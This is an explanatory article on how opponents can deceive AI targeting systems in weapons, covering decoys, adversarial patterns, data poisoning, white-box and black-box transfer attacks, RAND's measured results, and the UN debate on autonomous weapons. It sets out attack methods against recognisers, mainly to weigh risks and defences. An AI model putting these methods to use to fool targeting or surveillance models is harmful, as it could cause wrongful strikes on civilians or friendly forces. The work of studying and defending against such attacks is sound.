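# Deceiving military AI targeting systems: how opponents can cause misses, wrong strikes and premature fire

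## How an automated weapon decides to fire

Many weapons find, identify or engage targets with little or no human help. Warship guns that shoot at incoming missiles have worked this way for decades, and drones that pick out vehicles in camera images are more recent. These weapons react to something a sensor can measure, such as a radar echo, engine heat, a radio emission or a shape in an image. An opponent who learns what a weapon reacts to can hide, imitate or change it. The weapon may then let a real target pass, strike the wrong object, fire at the wrong moment or waste its ammunition.

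People disagree about how much it matters that opponents can deceive autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Some critics hold that this vulnerability makes the weapons unfit for use. Others think armed forces can manage it, as they have managed earlier countermeasures, and still others regard deceiving such a weapon as a legitimate defence. The disagreement concerns what happens between a sensor reading and a shot.

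### The engagement chain

Armed forces divide the targeting process in different ways. NATO's sequence for targets that appear at short notice is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, according to the international lawyer Aurel Sari in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). To trace how a deception affects a weapon, five steps are enough, which together form the engagement chain: detect, classify, track, authorise and release.

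Detection picks out an object from its background, for example as an echo stronger than the clutter around it or a warm patch on a cold field. Classification labels the object. Older weapons do this with written rules or by comparing the object's signature with a stored library. Newer ones may use a recogniser, a trained model that finds objects in sensor data and labels them, usually with a score for how well each object fits its label. Tracking joins successive detections into the path of a single object and predicts where it will be next. Authorisation is permission to attack that object, given by a person or by a rule that a person wrote earlier. Release is the shot or, for a loitering munition (a flying weapon that circles until it finds something to attack), the final dive.

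Each step uses only the output of the previous step. If the software fails to distinguish a tank from the treeline, later steps will not process the tank, and a lorry mislabelled as a rocket launcher will still have that label at authorisation.

People make much of the decision to fire before they switch the weapon on. They choose the category of target, build the profile that the weapon will compare with what it senses, and set how confident a match must be. The Lieber Institute article illustrates this with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy orbits, searches for emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a confirmed match. The weapon selects which emitter to hit, but people have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled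 the library and set the required confidence. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon with an optical seeker, makes more of the decision itself, because its recognition mode matches the camera's view against learned characteristics of a target type, which serve as a proxy for the facts that make an object a lawful target.

A weapon can hit a protected object even when its recogniser makes no mistake. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus is protected by then, but a weapon that correctly recognised it would still hit it. Tanks, warships and military radars carry much less of this risk because they are military by nature, so the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to such objects.

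### Where a person approves, supervises or is absent

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies these weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to find any tank of that model is selecting its own targets. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that a person can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. Academic writers call a human who must approve an attack "in the loop" and one who can interrupt it "on the loop".

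Some weapons fire automatically under human supervision because attacks can come too fast for a person to approve each shot. An incoming missile, for example, may leave a warship's crew only seconds to respond. The ship's defensive gun uses radar to measure how an object is moving and engages any object that meets fixed conditions set by its designers. A person decides when to turn on the automatic mode, watches, and can halt the firing. DoD normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage objects rather than people and protect crewed vessels, vehicles or bases from sudden or massed attack.

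A person chooses a homing missile's target, and the missile has to find it. Some missiles lock on only after launch, when nobody is watching through the seeker. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures meant to ensure that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. If something else in view resembles the target, the seeker may follow that instead. A weapon can therefore be open to deception even if the directive doesn't class it as autonomous.

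Drones with learned recognition vary in how much control they leave to the operator. Operators flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 largely by hand and gave up control only at the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Altius drone's manufacturer markets it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. Russia's V2U can reportedly do everything from finding a target to striking it without an operator.

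Software that proposes targets only ranks or flags objects for staff, who decide whether to strike them with a separate weapon. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a hypothetical system of this kind that searches for one valuable enemy asset in camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. There is far too much data for people to read, so they review only what the software has flagged. They may catch a false alarm, but they will not see the asset if the software misses it. Use of such tools is growing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which draws on documents seen by Bloomberg.

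The same drone can be classified differently depending on who is classifying it. Just Security argues that a weapon is autonomous partly because its owners choose to let it act alone, so the Altius, run with a human approving each attack, is in practice semi-autonomous. A group of government experts at the United Nations, working on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons, instead bases its characterisation on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended, as the chair explains in a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026. The group adopted its report by consensus that day, according to a later United Nations transcript, but the report creates no binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states' review conference in November agreed only to further talks. The American definitions may also change,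 because in mid-2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its directive.

Lawyers also disagree about when the human judgement has to take place. According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make would be lawful. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target before the weapon has found one. The machine has to confirm that a particular object is a launcher and not a civilian van, and it can do so only after activation. This timing matters for deception because the person who activates the weapon can limit the area, the duration and the types of target, but cannot inspect a decoy (an object or signal made to pass for a real target) that the opponent sets out an hour later.

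### What an opponent can gain from each error

Three kinds of error can produce the results an opponent may want. In a false positive, the system accepts something as a target when it is not one. In a false negative, the system fails to detect or accept a real target. In a tracking error, the system has found a real object but is wrong about its position, its movement, or which of several nearby objects it has been following.

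The oldest aim is to make the weapon miss, and the most direct way is to cause a false negative. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes an enemy fighter jet for a bird. A tracking error can also cause a miss later, when the weapon accepts the right aircraft as its target but then loses it and heads for the wrong place.

To cause a strike on the wrong object, the opponent must produce a false positive or make the track jump from the real target to something beside it. The harm depends on what that object is. If it is an inflatable dummy, the weapon wastes one round. Alhajjar mentions the worse case of an autonomous weapon mistaking a friendly combat vehicle for an enemy one, and striking a civilian vehicle would be worse still.

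Mistimed fire is harder to attribute to a single type of error. In a false positive, a gun classifies a decoy as a target and fires before the real attack arrives. In a tracking error, a weapon tracks the right object but miscalculates its distance or speed, so it fires too soon or too late. A false negative lasting only a few seconds can also delay fire until the target has got past.

Large numbers of false positives waste ammunition when a weapon fires automatically. When software only proposes targets, they waste staff time instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys can overwhelm the people who review detections until the reviewers have to ignore the system altogether. Real targets then go unexamined along with the false ones.

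### Points of attack, and what the attacker has to know

An opponent can alter the scene that the sensor observes, using camouflage, dummy vehicles or adversarial patterns. An adversarial pattern is computed to make a recogniser err, typically by measuring how small changes to an image shift the model's output, and often it would not mislead a person. The opponent can also interfere with the signal that reaches the sensor, either by jamming, which drowns the signal out, or by spoofing, which supplies a false one. Altering the data after the sensor has recorded it requires access to the military network. Zhang and colleagues leave it aside for that reason, and add that an intruder with such access could launch more destructive attacks anyway.

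An opponent can also interfere earlier, through data poisoning. This means tampering with the examples a model learns from so that the finished model makes the errors the opponent wants. The tampering may happen years before the weapon reaches a battlefield, and the opponent must then present the object that triggers the error to a weapon that uses the poisoned model.

If a drone crashes more or less intact, the opponent may recover its recognition model. Having the model causes no error by itself, but it lets the opponent rehearse attacks. Researchers call an attack made with full knowledge of the model a white-box attack, and one made without access to it a black-box attack. The black-box attacker trains a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it, and relies on those inputs to fool the real model too. When they do, the attack is said to transfer.

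Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing more about the target model, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten everyday categories. Their model labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. A white-box attack cut that to 8%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. An attacker who had the training data and the network's design, but not its trained parameters, reduced accuracy to 10%. Accuracy was 16% when the attacker had the training data but guessed the design wrongly, and 15% when the attacker knew the design but used their own data. A black-box attacker, who had neither the training data nor the design, reduced accuracy to 18%. When the experimenters also blurred that attacker's training images, to imitate an opponent with a different camera, accuracy was 20%.

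Secrecy therefore protected this model very little. But the model was a simple network that performed poorly even on clean images, and the experimenters altered the picture files directly, which an opponent facing a camera on a distant aircraft cannot do. The experimenters warn that results will vary from case to case and advise the Pentagon to run similar measurements on the models it uses. Each piece of knowledge the attacker lacks means more work and a somewhat weaker attack, and this ordering is more informative than the percentages.

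They also considered splitting the training data to build several models, so that if an enemy stole one, another could replace it. They judged this generally more harmful than protective unless data is unlimited, because each model is trained on less data and performs worse.

### The firing threshold

Before a recogniser's score can trigger a weapon, someone has to set a threshold, which is how high the score must be. The following example, in which all the figures are invented, shows how decoys affect that threshold.

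Suppose a sensor surveys 1,000 objects, of which 20 are valid targets, and the system accepts 90% of the valid targets and 1% of everything else. It nominates 18 valid targets and about 10 other objects, so about 65% of its nominations are right. Even a 1% error rate produces this many false nominations because it applies to 980 objects. If the opponent adds 100 decoys and the system accepts half of them, it makes 50 more false nominations. Only 23% of its nominations are then right, although it performs as well as before on the original 1,000 objects.

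The operators can respond by raising the threshold. Suppose the system then accepts 60% of valid targets, 10% of decoys and 0.1% of the rest.

| | No decoys | 100 decoys | 100 decoys, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid targets accepted, of 20 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Valid targets missed | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Decoys accepted | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Other objects accepted, of 980 | about 10 | about 10 | about 1 |
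| Total nominations | about 28 | about 78 | about 23 |
| Share of nominations that are right | 65% | 23% | 52% |

At the higher threshold, the share of correct nominations recovers to 52%, but the system misses 8 valid targets instead of 2. Decoys can thus cause both false positives while the threshold is low and false negatives once operators raise it in response. The mere expectation of decoys may be enough to cause these misses. If operators raise the threshold and no decoys appear, about 92% of nominations are correct, but the system still misses the same 8 targets, 6 more than at the lower threshold.

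An opponent can offset the stricter setting by using more decoys. If it can afford 400 instead of 100, the recogniser accepts 40 of them, and the share of correct nominations falls back to 23%. The cost of a decoy relative to that of a round then matters as much as how good the recogniser is.

The best threshold also depends on ammunition. Suppose the weapon has 20 rounds, fires at its nominations in random order and always hits. Without decoys, it destroys about 13 valid targets. With 100 decoys, it destroys about 5 at the original threshold and about 10 at the stricter one. A force short of ammunition should therefore raise the threshold. A force with rounds to spare and no civilians nearby might prefer to keep the original threshold and shoot at everything the weapon nominates. DoD recognises this trade-off in its definition of failure, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended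 engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing.

The same definition lists human error, malfunctions and faulty code alongside jamming, spoofing and decoys. The difference between accidental and deliberate causes matters a great deal to anyone estimating how reliable a weapon is, though it may not matter to the person who is hit. In the invented figures, the system wrongly accepts 1% of ordinary objects. Fog, dust or an odd viewing angle will change that rate, but a tester who samples enough ordinary scenes can estimate it. An opponent, however, decides how many decoys to put out and can keep altering them until the system accepts more than half. Alhajjar points out that armed forces most want machines in enemy-held or contested areas, because those are the most dangerous for soldiers, and that the other side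 has the most control there over what a sensor will find.

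## The view that deception makes autonomous weapons unfit for use

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mainly made legal and moral arguments. They doubt that a machine can tell soldiers from civilians, and they object to letting it make the decision to kill. Deception is a separate argument against these weapons, and it applies even if they work well when nobody interferes with them. A targeting system could make fewer mistakes than a soldier in every test its makers devise and still be unfit for war if opponents can make it err whenever they choose.

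The argument has five premises, which different writers defend:

1. Learned recognisers make errors that people do not foresee.
2. An opponent can search for those errors and then cause them on purpose.
3. An error found in one weapon recurs in every weapon that runs the same model.
4. If no person approves the attack, nobody notices the deception until the weapon has fired.
5. Some of the resulting strikes will hit civilians.

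### Errors that an opponent can search for

The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, cites a well-known laboratory experiment in which researchers made an image classifier label a turtle as a rifle by changing details that a person would ignore. He argues that people find it hard to predict when such an attack will work, and that even if they could estimate how likely it is, they might not be able to predict what the system would do next. Both difficulties undermine any overall estimate of the system's reliability.

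*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong outputs in another. A stricter firing threshold then helps little, because a false target may score as high as a real one.

A report from Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the vulnerability to inherent limitations of the AI methods it examined. If that is right, developers cannot fix it like an ordinary software bug. But Danks and the Belfer Center both rely largely on demonstrations with everyday images and road signs, which leaves open whether similar patterns work on a vehicle that a weapon sees from a distance.

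Causing such errors takes careful work, such as calculating the changes to an image or placing tape on a stop sign in just the right way. Danks thinks this may reassure people that the errors will be rare in ordinary life, but not in war, where the other side has the time, the ability and a strong reason to construct the attack. Deceiving a sensor also doesn't always take advanced technology. During the Vietnam War, communist troops drove animals past American sensors on jungle trails and played the sensors recordings of vehicles, and aircraft bombed places where there were no troops.

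### How one error can spread

Scharre (2016) gives the best-known statement of the repeated-error argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he describes a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type fail in the same way. He also warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. Enemy manipulation is one of several causes he lists, along with hacking and unexpected interactions.

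Running the same model in every weapon makes it more likely that one trick will fool them all, as an invented example shows. Suppose a trick has a one in ten chance of fooling a guard, and an opponent tries it on 100 guards who each judge independently. It will fool about 10 of them, and the chance that it fools more than 30 is below one in a million. If the guards are replaced with 100 weapons that run the same model and see the same scene, the trick has a nine in ten chance of fooling none of them and a one in ten chance of fooling all 100. The average is still 10, but total failure is no longer practically impossible.

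The opponent can also improve these odds by rehearsing. With ten different tricks, each with an independent one in ten chance of working on the model, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. An opponent who has captured a weapon can test the tricks on it and then use any that work against other weapons running the same model. Testing them on one captured human guard would reveal much less about how other guards would react.

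Real weapons would not fail quite so uniformly, because they approach from different angles and in different light. Soldiers are not fully independent either, since they share training and orders. The example therefore exaggerates the contrast, but some contrast remains as long as copies of a model resemble each other more than soldiers do. Armed forces could reduce it by using several models, though dividing the training data among them would usually make each one perform worse.

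### Late discovery and harm to civilians

A person who approves each shot has a chance to notice that a supposed tank is standing in a school playground. With an autonomous weapon, nobody has that chance unless someone is supervising it and can interrupt in time. ARI argues that even supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions", because operators tend to trust the machine, have little time to decide and cannot keep up with its speed. How often people catch such errors is an empirical question, but the premise doesn't depend on a claim as strong as ARI's. It requires only that a weapon acting alone can complete several attacks before anyone learns that the first was a mistake.

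Deception can harm civilians even when the opponent doesn't intend it to. If an army makes its tanks look like buses to a weapon's sensor, the weapon's owners may respond by setting it to attack anything that looks like a bus, and it then hits real buses. An unscrupulous opponent might even want a strike on a hospital for the outrage it would cause, and lawyers would then have to settle who was responsible. The danger to civilians depends heavily on where the weapon operates. Far out at sea, a deceived weapon may waste ammunition or hit its own side, but few civilians are at risk.

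### Deceived analysis and escalation

Danks worries less about opponents deceiving weapons than about them deceiving the software that analyzes intelligence. For weapons, he recommends keeping people in or on the loop, since a pattern made to fool a machine rarely fools a person. People often can't provide that check in intelligence work, because software sorts far more data than they could read. Decision-makers may then rely on information that an opponent has distorted, and the result may be as bad as if the opponent had fooled a weapon directly.

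Danks sees several difficulties with asking the software to show its evidence. Allowing only explainable models may limit performance. Some sensors do part of the analysis on board and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to check it. Even if the evidence survives, there may be no time to look at it.

Danks's extreme case is nuclear warning. A government can leave the launch decision entirely to humans and still use AI to process the sensor data they rely on. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Nobody had deceived the system, and Petrov had other reasons for doubt, including how few missiles it reported. Danks worries about an officer whose other evidence has also passed through software that an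 opponent has misled. He offers no case in which this has happened, and says AI may or may not already be in use for nuclear warning.

He also asks whether automated military systems could set each other off, as trading programs have done in stock market "flash crashes". Deception could start such a sequence. If a decoy causes one side's weapon to fire, the other side's automatic defences respond to a real shot, and the first side takes that response as confirmation that it was under attack. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) points out that exchanges can suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent. The comparison with markets is limited because weapons, unlike trading programs, take time to travel and can run out of ammunition. It fits missile defence and electronic warfare better than slow drones.

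### What conclusion the premises support

Critics draw at least three conclusions from these premises. Some say a human should have to approve each attack, some say forces should be allowed to use autonomous weapons only against certain targets or in certain places, and others say the weapons should be banned. Each conclusion also depends on further premises, which differ among the three.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else must be true |
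|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | Unforeseen errors, deliberate search, late discovery | People catch enough of the deceptions in the time they have |
| Limits on targets or places | Unforeseen errors, deliberate search, harm to civilians | Within the limits, a deceived weapon does tolerable damage |
| A ban | All five | Neither approval, limits nor better technology reduces the harm enough |

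An army has reason enough to require human approval of attacks if deceived weapons might attack its own troops, even if the errors aren't repeated and no civilians are at risk. But the case for required approval depends on people being good at catching errors, and ARI's claim about supervision casts doubt on that. If operators approve whatever the machine proposes, requiring their approval changes little, so a critic who accepts ARI's claim has to explain why approving attacks would work better than supervising them. Approval might work better if operators had more time and independent information, but then the rule has to require those too.

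The ICRC proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Deception weakens this limit somewhat, because a weapon permitted to attack only tanks may still mistake a civilian vehicle for one. A limit on where the weapon may operate is less vulnerable to deception, because no trick can make the weapon hit civilians if it stays inside an area that has none.

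A complete ban is hardest to justify from deception alone because the argument only partly applies to some weapons. A warship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles can waste ammunition on decoys, but it often operates far from civilians, and the crew may have no time to approve each shot. Many supporters of a ban therefore aim it at weapons without meaningful human control, which may or may not include the gun, depending on how such control is defined. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, also link the vulnerabilities of AI to the need for meaningful human control. People who object on principle to machines killing people would still support a ban if engineers solved the problem of deception.

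None of the three conclusions addresses Danks's concern about analysis. A state that gave up autonomous weapons could still bomb the wrong building because an opponent had fooled the software that proposed it as a target.

### Who uses the argument, and the UN talks

ARI uses the argument openly. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, distributes Scharre's report, although he wrote it to help defence professionals think about the risks. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues more broadly that inaction would leave civilians exposed to rapidly advancing military technology.

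JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a legal dispute between states over whether existing humanitarian law sufficiently covers these weapons. Russia maintained that it does, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Most participating governments answered that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. An opponent's ability to deceive the weapons could strengthen that argument, but JURIST does not report it among their grounds.

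The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states regarded the draft as a basis for negotiation by September 2026. Brazil had spoken on behalf of 42 such states a year earlier.

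Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then tried to turn the draft into a treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject.

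That support did not prevail at the review conference in November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The final agreement gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and leaves its legal form open. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, according to the Associated Press. The conference's Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. At the end of 2026, some observers were urging supporters of binding rules to consider a process outside the convention, where a single state could not block them.

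### The objection that people are deceived too

One objection to this view is that people can be deceived too. In 1944 the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to persuade German commanders that the main invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. Soldiers also fire at decoys and at their own side. According to this objection, critics compare the machine with an observer whom nobody can fool, when they should compare it with the soldier who would otherwise decide. If opponents fool soldiers more often than machines, forbidding the machine could lead to more deaths, including those of civilians.

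Danks replies that no ordinary deception would lead an intelligence officer to see a turtle as a rifle. His example shows that machines fall for tricks that people would see through. But people are also fooled, sometimes in ways a machine might resist, and we can't determine from his example which happens more often in war.

The critics have a better reply, based on scale and speed. A deceived soldier usually makes one mistake at a time, and those nearby may see it and stop, whereas a hundred copies of a deceived model may all have fired before the first report comes back. The example of the German commanders counts against this argument, because the Allies kept whole divisions in the wrong place by deceiving a few people. But that deception worked over weeks, during which the commanders could have reconsidered, and it did not automatically make every German gunner fire at the wrong thing.

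The reply is therefore strongest against large numbers of weapons that share a model, attack together and do not wait for anyone to check the first result. It is much weaker against a single munition, or a gun that a crew switches on for a few minutes and watches.

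## The view that armed forces can manage the problem

Many defence officials and researchers expect opponents to deceive automated weapons and still want to field them. Opponents also found ways to fool radar, sonar and heat-seeking missiles, and armed forces coped by repairing, replacing or working around the defeated systems. On this view, target-recognition systems need the same kind of upkeep.

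### Camouflage for machines

Bruce Draper told Federal News Network that the attacks are "sort of like camouflage for machines". He was then running a programme on defending AI against deception at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. He explained to FlightGlobal in 2020 that camouflage is an attempt to fool human eyes, and that people are devising ways to fool machines now that machines do more of the looking. He also told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that nothing had yet happened to give him nightmares, and that his programme was trying to keep it that way.

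Draper also noted that "what spoofs them is different from what spoofs us." An officer can fly over a camouflaged tank and judge whether a pilot would see it, but nobody can judge by eye whether a pattern will hide the tank from a recogniser. An army has to test the pattern on the recogniser, and its long experience of camouflage is a poor guide to the result.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND give the fullest statement of this view, in work sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They compare military AI with radio and radar in the Second World War, which both sides kept using even though each repeatedly found ways to defeat the other's equipment. In their account, it mattered how quickly a side recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, took it out of use and issued a replacement.

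The air war over Germany shows the pattern. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of foil strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes, and the British lost few bombers. German night fighters soon changed their tactics and later received a radar that the foil affected less. By the following winter British losses were heavy again. The British had held the foil back for more than a year, largely because they feared the Germans would copy it.

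### Why an attacker might not bother

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks computed to hide objects from military AI pose less risk than academic research implies, partly because they are hard to prepare. An attacker without knowledge of the target model has to collect and label images to train a substitute. The attack must then work on a physical object, and the attacker can't control the sensor's distance or angle. In their own trials, patterns that almost completely defeated a recogniser when added to image files worked much less reliably on a real vehicle. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the original researchers had picked their best examples.

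Their evidence on how much attackers need to know about a system is weaker than their evidence on how attacks are delivered. They concede that knowing more about the model gave only a minor advantage in their test on small photographs. DARPA's *GARD*, a description of Draper's programme, adds that newer attacks need less and less knowledge of the system. *SAIPAS* (2025), a simulation of attacks on radar recognition, removes the need to know the viewing angle but leaves improving results against unknown models to future work.

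People who hold this view also argue that simpler methods often work better than computed attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on software that identifies speakers, which an army might use on intercepted communications. The software named the right speaker in 82% of unaltered Mandarin voice clips. A computed attack too faint for a listener to notice lowered that to 70%. Plain static lowered it to 56% and a slight loss of recording quality to 32%, though a person could still follow the speech. Turning down the volume lowered it only to 75%.

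The test was somewhat unfair to the computed attack, because other researchers had designed it to fool transcription software. Zhang and colleagues mention a newer attack, built for speaker recognition, that needs no inside knowledge and succeeded in 70–100% of laboratory trials over the air. They think attacks on audio "could be approaching operational relevance".

If static works better than a computed attack, a sensible opponent will use static, and the software will still fail. The finding therefore helps an army decide which threat to prepare for, but it does not show that the army's software is safe. Even an ordinary method like static can pose an unfamiliar problem, because the static that defeated the software would not have stopped a human listener from understanding the message.

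*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND work and agrees that academic attacks may fail in real conditions. But it argues that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical, provided the attacker can get into the network. Zhang and colleagues had excluded network intrusion. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, is also less reassuring about physical attacks. It reports some against aerial imagery that still worked despite changes in scale and conditions.

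### Noticing, repairing and redeploying

Supporters also argue that a trick loses its value once the defender has seen it. Engineers can retrain the model on examples of the attack, and it will then usually resist it. Draper describes a preventive version, adversarial training, in which developers train the model on expected attacks from the start. Zhang and colleagues call updating a model against a specific known attack "often trivial". When they retrained a radar recogniser in simulation, it regained nearly all the performance it had lost.

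They arrange the work as a cycle adapted from the American strategist John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The times are their rough estimates.

| Step | What the force does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that an opponent is fooling the system | Highly variable: depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks, or statistical alerts |
| Repair | Develops software patches, other countermeasures and new tactics | Days to weeks |
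| Redeploy | Installs the update and trains its people | Hours for software, weeks for people |

An invented example shows why the first step, noticing the deception, matters most. Suppose an opponent needs 30 days to prepare a new trick each time the old one stops working. If the defender takes 5 days to notice a trick and 10 to repair the model, the weapon can be deceived for 15 days in every 45, or a third of the time. Cutting the repair to 2 days reduces that to 19%. But if the defender takes 60 days to notice, the figure is 67% even with the 2-day repair.

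Detection is also the step that defenders control least. Zhang and colleagues admit that attacks that hide objects are hard to notice, because a system that has missed something raises no alarm. A false positive can also go unnoticed if the weapon destroys a decoy and its owners count that as a success. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in which one side's AI-assisted targeting appeared to be wiping out the enemy's artillery. Many of the targets it hit were decoys, and firing at them had revealed that side's own guns. That side had lost more than half its firing units by the time the exercise controllers stopped the exercise and told it what had happened, which no controllers would do in a war.

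Repairs can also be narrow. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, noted in *GARD* (2022) that defences for learned models tend to work only against particular attacks, so an opponent may need only a variation on the old trick. Draper's programme set out to find broader defences, and by March 2024 DARPA had passed some of its results to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Zhang and colleagues expect a stubborn opponent always to find a way through, but hope to make each success take so many resources that few opponents will keep trying.

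### What RAND advises

Zhang and colleagues want the Pentagon to begin with a threat assessment for each system, based on its mission and how well it must perform. The assessors should ask whether an opponent would want to interfere, what it could plausibly do to the system's outputs and what that would cost. They should then ask what countermeasures are available and what those would cost. A system that nobody has reason to attack, or that only a very costly attack could affect, needs less protection than the laboratory results might suggest.

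They also advise the Pentagon to deny opponents information, above all the model's parameters (the numerical values it learned in training) and its training data. A force can guard both on its own computers, but it has less control over the parameters once a drone carries them into enemy territory. Training data can stay at home, and guarding it also makes it harder to poison. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* warns that opponents could use poisoning to corrupt American surveillance and targeting models. Sam Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, also see data corruption as a possible military strategy now that armed forces rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data.

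Draper favours openness in research. In an article from DARPA (2021), he says that cryptography improved because its practitioners let anyone try to break their methods, and that his programme copied this approach. The two positions are compatible if researchers publish general methods of attack and defence while armed forces keep the details of particular weapons secret, much as cryptographers publish a cipher and hide the key. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a good cipher is secure as long as the key stays secret, whereas RAND's small model was easy to fool even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

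RAND also advises the Pentagon to follow the published research, reproduce new attacks to see which would matter in the field, and combine several sensors and image scales so that one trick rarely fools them all. It recommends having people watch for patterns of failure, which would shorten the first step of the repair cycle.

### The limits of the RAND study

Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide an object. They left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They suggested that a defender could train its model on the false positives that decoys produce, but did not test this. Their conclusion therefore applies to false negatives and offers little evidence about whether an opponent can make a weapon strike the wrong thing.

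They also tried only a few of the possible combinations of model and attack. They finished the research in August 2021 and warned that attacks that posed no significant operational risk then might pose one later.

Their scenario also differs from one involving an autonomous weapon, because people review every detection before anyone acts. If the opponent hides the target, the force loses an opportunity but can look again.

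### When the first failure is a strike on the wrong people

Repairing a targeting system after a failure prevents the same failure from recurring, but it does not help people the weapon has already hit. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the first failure is likely to be. A crew whose ship's gun wastes a burst on a decoy can learn from the mistake and carry on, but a software update the following week does not undo a drone strike on a bus full of civilians or a friendly patrol.

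The number of wrong strikes depends more on how quickly the force notices the fault and stops using the weapon than on how quickly it repairs the model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which they used AI to propose and rank targets. That is about 340 strikes a day, so a fault that nobody noticed for a week, a short time by RAND's estimates, would have been present during some 2,400 strikes. Most of those strikes might have been unaffected, and the example involves software that proposed targets, not autonomous weapons.

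Armed forces may fail to prevent a second mistake even when the first is obvious. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Ten days later Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Nobody had deceived the system, and American forces knew about the first mistake almost at once. Confirming what happened can take much longer when a strike kills civilians in enemy-held territory.

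Supporters can reply that a force need not take this risk from the start. It can first use a new weapon where few civilians are present, keep people supervising it, and relax the limits as it proves reliable. This is a sensible way to deal with accidental errors, which tend to show up with use. It works less well against an opponent who has found a trick and is saving it for an important battle, as the British saved their foil. The weapon would then build up a good record because nobody had yet tried to deceive it.

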